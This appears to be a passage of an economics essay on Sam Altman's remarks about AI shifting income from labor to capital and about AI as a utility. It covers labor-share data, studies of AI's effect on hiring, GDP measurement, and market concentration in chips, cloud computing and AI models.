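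Gizmodo mentioned that Ogunlesi "happens to be" an OpenAI director but did not accuse him of breaking any rule, and no public facts suggest that he did. Larger investors led the March round, which left BlackRock little room to win special terms.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, OpenAI was in talks for BlackRock and a group of funds from the United Arab Emirates to anchor the October round, and had set its own valuation of $1.4 trillion without negotiating it with a lead investor. OpenAI and BlackRock declined to comment. An anchor investor's willingness to pay helps persuade others that the price is right, so it would matter much more than in March that Ogunlesi took no part in the decision on either side. By early December OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion.

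## Altman's claim that AI shifts power from labor to capital

If data center investors earn the returns they hope for, some of those returns may come from money employers used to spend on wages. Ogunlesi didn't ask about this, but Altman raised it in the last three minutes of the conversation.

### The closing minutes

Ogunlesi's final question was whether people were thinking about AI's economic challenges in the right way. Altman replied that they were starting to, but added, "I don't think anyone knows what to do", according to Rev's transcript. He recalled a remark from the internet that societies have spent centuries learning to manage scarcity, and that almost none of what they learned will help them manage abundance. He also said that capitalism has depended on "somewhat of a power balance between labor and capital", and that this balance changes if it is "hard in many of our current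 jobs to outwork a GPU".

Altman said he had a list of ten such changes but had run out of time. He denied being "a long-term jobs doomer" and thought people would find new things to do, though he expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years. The "jobs doomer" line was part of Altman's last answer on stage, although Lichtenberg dated it to the previous December.

Workers have power over an employer who would struggle without them, and they lose that power if software can do their jobs. Economists can't easily measure this power, but they can measure the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The labor share tends to fall when workers are in a weak position to ask for raises. Altman's claim was about "current jobs", so it could hold for years even if he is right that new jobs will eventually appear.

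### When machines lower labor's share

How more machines affect labor's share of income depends mainly on how easily employers can use them in place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, employers use about σ% more machines per worker. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) explains that when σ is 1, firms add machines in the same proportion as machines get cheaper relative to wages, so the split of spending between machines and workers doesn't change. When σ is above 1, firms add machines faster than they get cheaper, and capital's share grows.

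Early growth models assumed that σ was exactly 1. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) recounts, economists then adopted a more flexible formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. If competition makes firms pay for each input according to what the last unit of it adds to output, then:

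capital's share ÷ labor's share = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K ÷ L)^ρ

Suppose that labor starts with 60% of income and capital with 40%, a ratio of 0.67, and that capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 2, ρ is one-half, so the ratio grows by the square root of ten, to 2.11, and labor's share falls to about 32%. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio shrinks tenfold and labor's share rises to about 94%. The same formula gives the change in output and wages:

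| Elasticity (σ) | Labor share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 32% | 3.5 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

Even in the bottom row, where labor's share almost halves, the average wage nearly doubles, but capital owners' income grows almost sixfold. Workers in that economy could afford much more than before and still have far less influence over it.

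Wages can also fall if AI is a close enough substitute for workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as competing with workers for the same tasks, and treats it separately from buildings and ordinary machines. In the model, more AI lowers labor's share of income whenever the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. Between those two values, more AI raises wages even though labor's share falls.

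Most estimates of the elasticity for the American economy are below 1. A 2020 review by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), put the long-run figure between 0.45 and 0.87. At those values, extra machines would raise labor's share. However, the estimates come from decades in which most machines needed someone to operate them. A truck is of little use without a driver, but an AI agent can write and test a program without an operator. When Altman says that people will struggle to outwork a GPU, he is in effect predicting a much higher elasticity than economists have measured for older machines.

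### From the payroll to the token bill

A freelancer's fee is mostly labor income. If a company buys tokens instead, the money goes to a model provider, which spends much of it on chips, buildings and power. Some of it still ends up as wages for engineers, electricians and others, but a larger part goes to the owners of compute.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked for this switch in records covering thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025. The records came from Ramp, the company-finance business where Stevens works. Stevens compared spending on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr with spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the companies that had used the marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The companies that had relied on freelancers most spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance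 spending.

On that figure, a company that replaces $100 of freelance work with AI pays OpenAI or Anthropic $3 and has $97 left to keep as profit or pass on to customers through lower prices. The freelancer's lost income therefore goes mostly to the company's shareholders and customers, not to whoever owns the data center. If token prices fall, the AI company's share shrinks further. The shift from labor to capital that Altman describes could thus be large even if selling tokens turned out to be a poor business.

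The three-cent figure is probably too low as a general estimate. It was 30 cents in the next group of companies, which had relied less on freelancers. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers and other infrastructure a company may need to make AI useful. The heaviest users of freelancers had also spent an unusually large amount on them in late 2021, so part of the later drop may have been a return to normal. Stevens cautions that companies could replace freelancers even while total employment in the economy grows.

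### What economists expect

The economist Pascual Restrepo argued in 2025 that if computers can do all the work that growth depends on, wages will settle at the cost of the computing needed for the same job. If an agent could do a month of bookkeeping for $200, for example, no employer would pay a person much more than $200 for equally good work. The price of metered AI would then limit wages, and labor's share of income would approach zero as compute grew.

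Other economists expect the tasks AI can't do to keep wages high. If a job has ten steps and AI does nine of them almost for free, the employer still needs a person for the tenth, and can afford to pay more for it because the other nine cost so little. Radiology has worked this way so far. Software now flags suspicious areas in scans, but the economists Makridis and Johnston point out that American hospitals offered a record 1,451 training positions in radiology in 2025. Doctors still make the final diagnosis and explain it to the patient. The argument holds only while AI can't do the tenth step, and even then, people who have lost other jobs may compete for that work and push its pay down.

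Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives a reason why labor could keep a high share of income even if AI could do everything. Some people will always prefer a human musician or nurse. As machines make other goods so plentiful that one more is worth very little, spending would shift toward human work, which stays scarce because there is never more than one worker per person. In the essay's model, even a mild preference for human work can keep the labor share high. But people would have to keep this preference even when machines are very good company, and it would help those whose work others want to watch or receive in person more than it would help accountants.

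Altman hoped that people would "figure out new things to do". *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models how new tasks would affect labor's share of income. In the simulation, that share falls as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear, or about 60% if new tasks fully offset the automated ones. These results follow from the model's assumptions and don't indicate which case is more likely.

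Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, questions whether labor's share of income matters much. The share was high in the recessions of 2008 and 2020 because profits fell more than pay, yet those were bad years for workers. Total pay after inflation has kept growing while the share has declined. This is a good answer to the claim that workers are getting poorer, but Altman was talking about power. An owner whose income grows sixfold while wages double can outbid workers for houses and spend far more on politics.

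### The labor share in 2026

American workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country, as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that this put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) refers to GDP, which measures the value of what the country produces, but the figure is a share of gross domestic income. The two totals are equal in theory but differ slightly in practice.

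Only part of the other half went to capital. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York broke down income in the second quarter, when workers got 50.4%. Nearly 17% was depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10% was taxes on production and corporate income. Profits after tax, interest and rents were about 17%, including rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Most of the rest was the income of proprietors and partners, which mixes pay for their work with a return on their investment.

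| Measure of labor's share | Level in 2026 | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay and benefits, of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter) | At least half in every year since 1929 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics series, nonfarm business | 52.8% (second quarter) | About 63% in the late 20th century |
| Employee pay and benefits, of net private income | 68.3% (second quarter) | About 75% in the 1970s, 69% in the late 1940s |

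The middle row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which reported 52.8% as the lowest level since the series began in 1947. The series leaves out government and nonprofits, and the Bureau assumes that business owners earn the same hourly pay for their work as employees. DiSalvo and York calculate that this assumption counts about half of proprietors' income as capital income today, up from less than a fifth in 1990, which exaggerates the decline.

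DiSalvo and York prefer the bottom row, which leaves out depreciation and taxes. By that measure, labor's share is low but not unprecedented, though capital's share has risen from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. But leaving out depreciation can hide income that workers lose to AI. If a company replaces clerks with chips that wear out in five years, much of its former payroll becomes depreciation, which is income for neither the clerks nor the shareholders.

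Most of the fall in labor's share of income happened before AI could have caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. According to DiSalvo and York, capital's share of net income made its largest recent jump in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a New York Fed analysis in Liberty Street Economics, found that labor's share had dropped only 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level and that the decline resembled those after earlier recessions. It occurred within industries rather than through a shift toward industries that employ fewer people. Replacing workers with AI would also lower the share within industries, so this pattern doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

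Some economists still find the decline worrying. In his Substack post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein noted that before 2000 the share usually rose when unemployment was low, but that recently it has fallen despite low unemployment. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reported that JPMorgan's Michael Feroli found that returns on capital rose after the pandemic and remained at the higher level. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026) replied that companies reinvested most of the growth in profits instead of paying it out. But reinvested profits still belong to shareholders, and in 2026 companies were investing heavily in data centers.

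### Inflation and productivity

If AI were behind the latest drop, productivity growth would probably have sped up, as each worker produced more without a matching raise. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly rates are volatile. Over the full year it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average since 1947 but is faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

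Inflation explains more of the recent fall. The labor share is hourly pay divided by productivity and by the price of output, and the bureau's release gives all three for the business sector:

| Year to the second quarter | Hourly pay | Productivity | Price of output | Implied change in labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +4.3% | +2.1% | +2.0% | About zero |
| 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | About −3% |

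Productivity grew at the same rate in both years, but in the second year prices rose much faster and pay rose more slowly. After inflation, hourly pay in nonfarm businesses was slightly lower than a year earlier. AI may have weakened workers' ability to ask for raises that kept up with prices, but a surge in the cost of living can outpace wages even without AI.

### Studies that look for AI's effect

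Researchers try to separate AI's effect on hiring from other influences, such as interest rates, by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't (Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market*). Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in the least exposed ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that the gap remained after it excluded technology companies and adjusted for interest rates and remote work, but it could not say definitively whether AI was the cause.

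AI agents are a more direct test of Altman's remark than chatbots, because they can complete work without a person. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach hundreds of AI models. Agents accounted for 8.5% of the tokens it handled in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. To estimate each public company's exposure to agents, the researchers measured how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in agents' token use. They compared these estimates with 34.8 million job advertisements.

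Job advertisements grew 4.7% less at companies with moderately high exposure (one standard deviation above average) than at companies with average exposure in the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. There was no such gap before the release. The gap was in junior and mid-level jobs, with no clear effect on senior ones. Advertised wages did not fall.

This is good evidence that agents have reduced hiring at some companies, but it rests on investors' guesses about which companies agents will affect. Share prices may also have moved with agents' token use for another reason, such as news about technology spending. The number of job advertisements can also differ from the number of hires, since a company can fill several positions from one advertisement or none.

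Makridis and Johnston studied an earlier period and found a better result for employment. Using records covering over 95% of American employers up to 2024, they compared industries in the same state and year by how exposed their workers were to AI. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 10% more output, 3.9% more jobs and a 4.8% larger total wage bill. Because wages make up roughly 60% of output in their calculation, workers got about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output, and the rest went to capital. Total wages fell slightly where AI could work without people.

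They add that this lowers the labor share by five percentage points, but their figures imply a drop of about three, from 60% to 57% (60% × 1.048 ÷ 1.10). Either way, the pattern resembles the model with an elasticity above 1, in which wages grow but capital's income grows faster. The data end before most companies used agents, so they can't show whether the gain in jobs lasted.

The evidence on wages conflicts. Makridis and Johnston found that hourly pay rose by about 1% with greater exposure to AI, while *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) found that wages grew more slowly in more exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023, with no clear effect on employment. The second study compared only 22 broad groups of occupations, and during those years a shortage of restaurant and warehouse workers raised pay in jobs with little exposure.

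*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, found that AI had raised labor productivity at their companies by amounts that varied between sectors. These gains haven't yet pushed national productivity growth above its long-run average. For now, the evidence that AI has slowed hiring for young and junior workers is much stronger than the evidence that it has lowered labor's share of the whole economy.

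### Whether GDP could fall while life improves

Shortly before the remark about capitalism, Altman told Ogunlesi that AI could bring a productivity boom in which quality of life rises but GDP "in the way we currently measure it, goes down and down". He compared this to a very long period of deflation, or falling prices.

Deflation affects nominal and real GDP differently. Nominal GDP is the value of everything the economy produces at current prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes to show whether the economy produced more. Suppose an economy sells 100 AI tasks at $10 each and 100 haircuts at $20 each. The price of an AI task then falls to $1 and people buy 300, while haircuts stay the same.

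| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tasks | 100 at $10 | 300 at $1 | |
| Haircuts | 100 at $20 | 100 at $20 | |
| Nominal GDP | $3,000 | $2,300 | −23% |
| Real GDP, at old prices | $3,000 | $5,000 | +67% |
| Real GDP, by the US method | | | +35% |

The US method averages growth measured at old prices with growth measured at new prices, so that AI tasks don't count for too much once they are cheap. In this example, Altman's prediction comes true for nominal GDP but not for real GDP, which people usually mean when they say the economy grew.

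A long fall in nominal GDP is unlikely. Customers in the example save $700, which they could spend on something else, such as better haircuts or larger homes. Central banks also try to prevent deflation, because a borrower whose income falls still owes the same amount. They can cut interest rates and create money, though Japan's experience since the 1990s shows that this doesn't always work quickly.

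Real GDP could fall while life improved if AI moved work out of the market. Someone who used to pay an accountant $300 might do the same tax return with a free chatbot. GDP then loses $300 of accounting, and statisticians don't count the return that the person completed at home. Total output could still rise if the accountant found other work. But if many accountants happily retired early, measured output could shrink even though few people were worse off. Altman is right that GDP would be a poor guide to well-being in that case.

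Nothing like this was happening in 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reported that nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter and real GDP at 1.5%. Consumer prices rose at a rate of 5.3%. AI was getting much cheaper for a given level of ability, but households spend far more on housing, food and energy than on it.

Lichtenberg compared Altman's prediction to "ghost GDP", an idea from a scenario that Citrini Research published in February. In that scenario, AI raises measured output, but the income never reaches ordinary people because machines don't buy consumer goods. According to Makridis and Johnston, the scenario ends with unemployment above 10% and a stock market crash. Altman described almost the opposite, an economy whose statistics look bad while people live well. GDP alone could be misleading in either case, but workers would have good reason to panic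 only in Citrini's scenario.

### Altman's position by June

In July 2025, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of jobs, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone". At the BlackRock summit, he warned about the next few years but was confident about the long run. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that by June 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had withdrawn their earlier predictions of mass job losses as both companies prepared to go public. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the two had begun to "walk back" their claims but that "the damage to public trust is done".

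The timing gives reason for suspicion, since a company about to sell shares gains little from telling voters that its products will take their jobs. But Altman's earlier warnings also helped to sell AI, by suggesting that it could soon do the work of expensive employees. He may have changed his mind because the national figures available by June showed no wave of job losses due to AI. He was still raising the question of who would own the capital, and that spring he was discussing with officials whether AI companies should give the public a stake.

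## Whether AI resembles electricity and water as an industry

The ownership of AI's capital would matter even more if one company sold all the AI in each place, as one company usually supplies the water. Altman compared how people will buy AI with how they buy electricity and water, but those industries are also unusual in that competition works badly and an unhappy customer often has no other supplier. AI has some of the features that cause this, though they are stronger in the data centers that run the models than in the models themselves, which are what Altman's customers would be paying for.

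### What utilities have in common

*AI as a Public Utility*, by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026), starts from Altman's remark and lists the features that utilities tend to share. American governments have applied utility law to railroads, telegraphs, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. No checklist would fit such different businesses, so lawmakers relied on overlapping similarities between them.

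Utilities usually supply something that people need in order to do something else, and AI fits this part of the description well. Hardly anyone wants electricity for its own sake, and most people who use AI want a working program or a finished letter.

Utilities also tend to sell services that customers can't resell to each other. A railroad could charge one town more than another because passengers in the cheaper town couldn't resell their journeys. AI fits this pattern less well because the resellers described earlier buy access to models by the token and sell it on, though an answer written for one person is rarely much use to another.

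Finally, something usually limits competition. Sitaraman names four possible limits, and two of them hardly apply to AI models. One is a network effect, which makes a service more valuable as more people join. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to a student when the neighbors use it, unless OpenAI learns from their chats. Another is the need for companies to connect with each other, as postal services do when a letter crosses a border. Claude can answer a question without any link to ChatGPT. The other two, natural monopoly and the cost of switching suppliers, are more plausible for AI.

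### Natural monopoly and the cost of training

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Let C(q) be the lowest cost at which a firm can produce the amount q. For a total output Q, the condition is that however several firms divide Q among themselves,

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ), where q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = Q

Water pipes are the standard example. A second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes, and the town's customers would pay for both sets.

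Training a model has a similar effect on costs, because a company pays for it once however many customers it serves. Suppose training costs $2 billion and each task then costs 10 cents to run:

| Tasks sold in total | Average cost, one firm | Average cost, two equal firms | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $2.10 | $4.10 | 95% |
| 10 billion | $0.30 | $0.50 | 67% |
| 100 billion | $0.12 | $0.14 | 17% |
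| 1 trillion | $0.102 | $0.104 | 2% |

This market is formally a natural monopoly at every size, because two firms always pay for training twice. But as the market grows, the duplicated training becomes a trivial share of the total cost. With a trillion tasks, customers could have a choice of two models for 2% more, and many would gladly pay that.

OpenAI's accounts suggest that its fixed costs are large. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) calculates that OpenAI spent roughly $3.5 billion on serving customers in the first quarter of 2026, and about $11.5 billion on everything else, including training, research and staff. Some of that $11.5 billion is not fixed, because a company with more customers needs more sales and support staff.

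A price war is a bigger threat to a second seller than duplicated costs. If two firms sold identical answers, each could take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. The price would fall toward 10 cents, which covers the cost of running a task but leaves nothing for training, and eventually one firm would give up. AI companies have some protection from this because their models differ, so a customer may stay with the more expensive one. A company short of compute also can't serve all its rival's customers, even if it charges less. And because models go out of date within months, a company that falls behind can try again with its next model.

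AI companies also partly choose how much to spend on training. A company that expects more customers has a reason to spend more on a better model, so the $2 billion in the example would probably grow with the market. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that such industries keep a few large sellers however much the market grows, because the leaders keep raising the amount a newcomer has to spend. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) also predicts a small number of companies at the frontier, partly because one model can serve many industries with minor changes.

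*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which customers' use of an AI system produces data that improves the system, which attracts more customers. The industry tends toward monopoly if the data improves the system fast enough compared with how quickly the data goes stale. The paper argues that the AI industry meets this condition because systems are trained on human feedback and on data made by other models.

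So far the market has not developed that way. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, even though ChatGPT has many more users than Claude. The theory may still prove right about particular kinds of data, such as records of agents doing office work, which a company with many business customers collects faster.

### Chips

*Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (Sitaraman, 2023), written for a Senate forum, divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company can dominate one layer and face strong competition in the next.

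Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026). Its position has probably weakened. Narechania, in *The AI Technology Stack*, put its share of the AI market at more than 80%, and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put its share of AI chips at about 70%. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but large customers are also buying elsewhere. In late October, OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips, and Parekh reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments were tied to Google's chips.

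Nvidia is still hard to avoid. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described its dominance as spreading from training to inference, where rivals had hoped to do better. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips as well as those that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI design for themselves, so a customer who leaves Nvidia usually still depends on TSMC.

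However, chips are goods, unlike most of what utilities sell. Companies ship them around the world, stockpile them and sell them secondhand. The chip layer, which has the most dominant company, therefore looks less like a utility than the layer above it.

### Cloud computing

Cloud companies own data centers and rent out the machines inside. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was 61%, almost the same as the 62% of a year earlier, although total spending had grown 55% to $168 billion. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three. Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered the top ten for the first time.

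Those shares cover all uses of the cloud, including payroll systems and video. Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta uses much of its share for its own products, so other companies have fewer large owners to rent from.

Changing cloud companies is also difficult. In his statement to the Senate forum, Sitaraman mentioned the fees that cloud companies charge for moving data out, multiyear contracts, and staff who know only one company's systems. The 2026 shortage made switching harder, since a customer who wanted to leave might not have found spare chips elsewhere.

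*Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) compares the four layers of the AI industry to an economy built on railroads. Chips are the coal, cloud computing is the railroad that carries it, models are the steel mills, and applications are the goods that factories make from the steel. A mine or mill often had only one railroad within reach, so lawmakers regulated the railroads' prices but not the steel mills'. By this analogy, the intelligence that Altman called a utility is the output of a steel mill. Cloud computing is the layer that most resembles a utility, and OpenAI is mainly a customer of that layer, since it rents most of its computing power.

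The railroad analogy exaggerates the cloud companies' power in one respect, because a company in Ohio can rent machines in Texas or Sweden, while a coal mine can't move to another railroad.

### Models and how easily customers switch

Surveys differ on which company leads in selling models to businesses. Menlo Ventures (2025) gave Anthropic 32% of business use in mid-2025, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta 9%. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of spending by very large companies around the end of 2025. Each investment firm found that a company it had invested in was ahead. But Menlo Ventures measured use, while a16z measured spending and surveyed only 100 technology chiefs.

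EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that those 100 executives expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic 18%. By the autumn Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI, which suggests that they were badly wrong, especially as OpenAI depends more on consumers.

Economists often summarize concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The available shares give these scores:

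| Layer | Largest shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by computing power (November 2026) | Nvidia about 60% | At least 3,600 |
| Cloud computing, all uses (third quarter of 2026) | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |
| Models, by business use (mid-2025) | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | At least 2,100 |
| Models, by large companies' spending (late 2025) | OpenAI about 56% | At least 3,100 |

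A household's water company would score 10,000. The table also doesn't show how secure the leaders are. Menlo Ventures found that OpenAI's share of the business market for models fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter less than two years later, whereas water companies don't lose customers to rivals on that scale.

OpenAI lost share even though only 11% of teams said they had recently changed model providers, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Market growth probably explains this. Business spending on models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, while OpenAI's share of use fell from 34% to 25%. If spending followed use, OpenAI's sales to businesses still rose by about three-quarters. Newcomers could gain share by winning new work. That will be harder once the market grows more slowly,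 and the cost of switching will then matter more.

Companies do switch AI models when they have good reason to. According to survey results quoted by Willison (2024), some moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, when Anthropic's model took the lead. The most common reasons for adopting a new model were security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). Many large companies also use Claude alongside OpenAI's models, so they can shift some of their work without ending a contract. A programmer may need only minutes to send a request to a different model, but rewriting the instructions and retesting whether an agent does its job can take weeks.

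### Applications

Applications are the programs that most people use, and this layer has the most sellers. In a second report, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that applications received more than half of businesses' AI spending. It also counted at least 50 AI products with annualized revenue above $100 million, including at least ten above $1 billion. Some of the largest are the model companies' own services for developers.

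Many of the other sellers depend on a supplier that is also a rival. A startup that sells a coding agent may have to buy its tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, all of which sell coding agents too. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends "Net Neutrality for AI"* describes a report by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan that includes the case of a startup treated unfairly by a model provider. The startup is like a mine owner who could ship only on a railroad that also owned mines. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much freedom their makers have.

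### Why models are not like pipes or power lines

Unlike kilowatt-hours, models vary in quality and price. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) compared seven models from five companies in July and found list prices from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens. Models also differ in ability, writing style, the requests they refuse and the mistakes they make. Token sizes vary between companies too, as described earlier. These differences make it harder for a customer to switch models at short notice than for a factory to switch to electricity from a different power plant.

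The other big difference is how companies reach their customers. A new water company would need its own pipes to every house, but a new AI company can reach anyone with an internet connection, using expensive local networks that internet providers already own. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, people on other continents could use it the same day.

The electricity industry has this division too. In Britain and many American states, rival power plants compete to sell electricity, while a single regulated company owns the local wires. Like the data centers that run AI, power plants are expensive to build and have to meet demand as it occurs. So Altman's comparison works better if a model provider is compared to a power plant than to the company that bills households. Power plants are not natural monopolies, although their owners can raise prices when supply is tight.

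### Running a model without a provider

One response to Altman's remark was that people could avoid the meter by running a model themselves. They can do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. How much this limits OpenAI's power depends on how good those models are.

Epoch AI's latest broad comparison, published in May, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight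 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Epoch AI put the average gap at around three months in October 2025, so the later figure does not suggest that open models are catching up. But they have become good enough for much more work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

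Running a good model at home is possible but rarely cheap. Novaknown describes a $6,699 MacBook Pro that runs OpenAI's largest open-weight model at up to 79 tokens a second. Running day and night at that speed, it would generate about 2.5 billion tokens a year. The same number of tokens from GPT-6 Luna would cost about $1,250 at developer prices, so the laptop would take more than five years to pay for itself, before counting electricity. Someone who was going to buy the laptop anyway, or who wants to keep medical records private, may still prefer to run a model at home.

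Running a model is cheaper on shared machines. To write each token, a chip has to fetch large parts of the model from memory. A busy data center can use one fetch to write the next token for many customers at once, while a laptop uses it for one person and sits idle for most of the day.

The strongest open models don't fit on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), according to Tunguz (2026). Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about eleven times as much as that MacBook has. Most companies that want to use it will have to rent machines. Customers can therefore use open-weight models without paying OpenAI or Anthropic, but they will often still have to pay a cloud company.

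Customers can benefit from open models without using them. Tunguz found in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. A company that charged far more than open models cost for the same ability would lose business, so they limit what it can charge for all but its newest models. This limit depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and its competitors spend heavily on training and could decide not to publish their next ones.

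### The computer utility of the 1960s

Altman was not the first to predict that computing would be sold on a meter. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy told an audience at MIT that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. Novaknown quotes him on the pricing: "Each subscriber needs to pay only for the capacity he actually uses."

The engineer Douglas Parkhill developed the idea in a 1966 book, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. He imagined many people using one large system remotely at the same time, each as if it were theirs alone. They would pay a flat charge plus an amount based on use, much as companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan do now.

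The idea made economic sense because large computers were much better value than small ones. According to a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, a computer that cost twice as much had four times the power, so one big machine could do the work of two machines half as powerful for about 30% less. That meets the definition of a natural monopoly. In 1965 MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began building Multics, which they called a "prototype computer utility".

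Customers reached the shared computers by telephone, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, opened an inquiry in 1966 into whether it should regulate the computing companies too. In 1971 it decided to leave data processing unregulated because many companies were already competing to sell it. The FCC worried more that telephone companies would use their control of the lines to favor their own computing businesses, so it required most of them to keep any such business in a separate company.

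Computers soon became part of the telephone network, and the distinction grew harder to apply. After a second inquiry, the FCC ruled in 1980 that it would keep regulating "basic" service, which carries a customer's information unchanged, but not "enhanced" service, which processes the information. After a third inquiry in the 1980s, it relaxed the rules on separate companies. ChatGPT would clearly have counted as an enhanced service, since it returns something different from what the customer sent.

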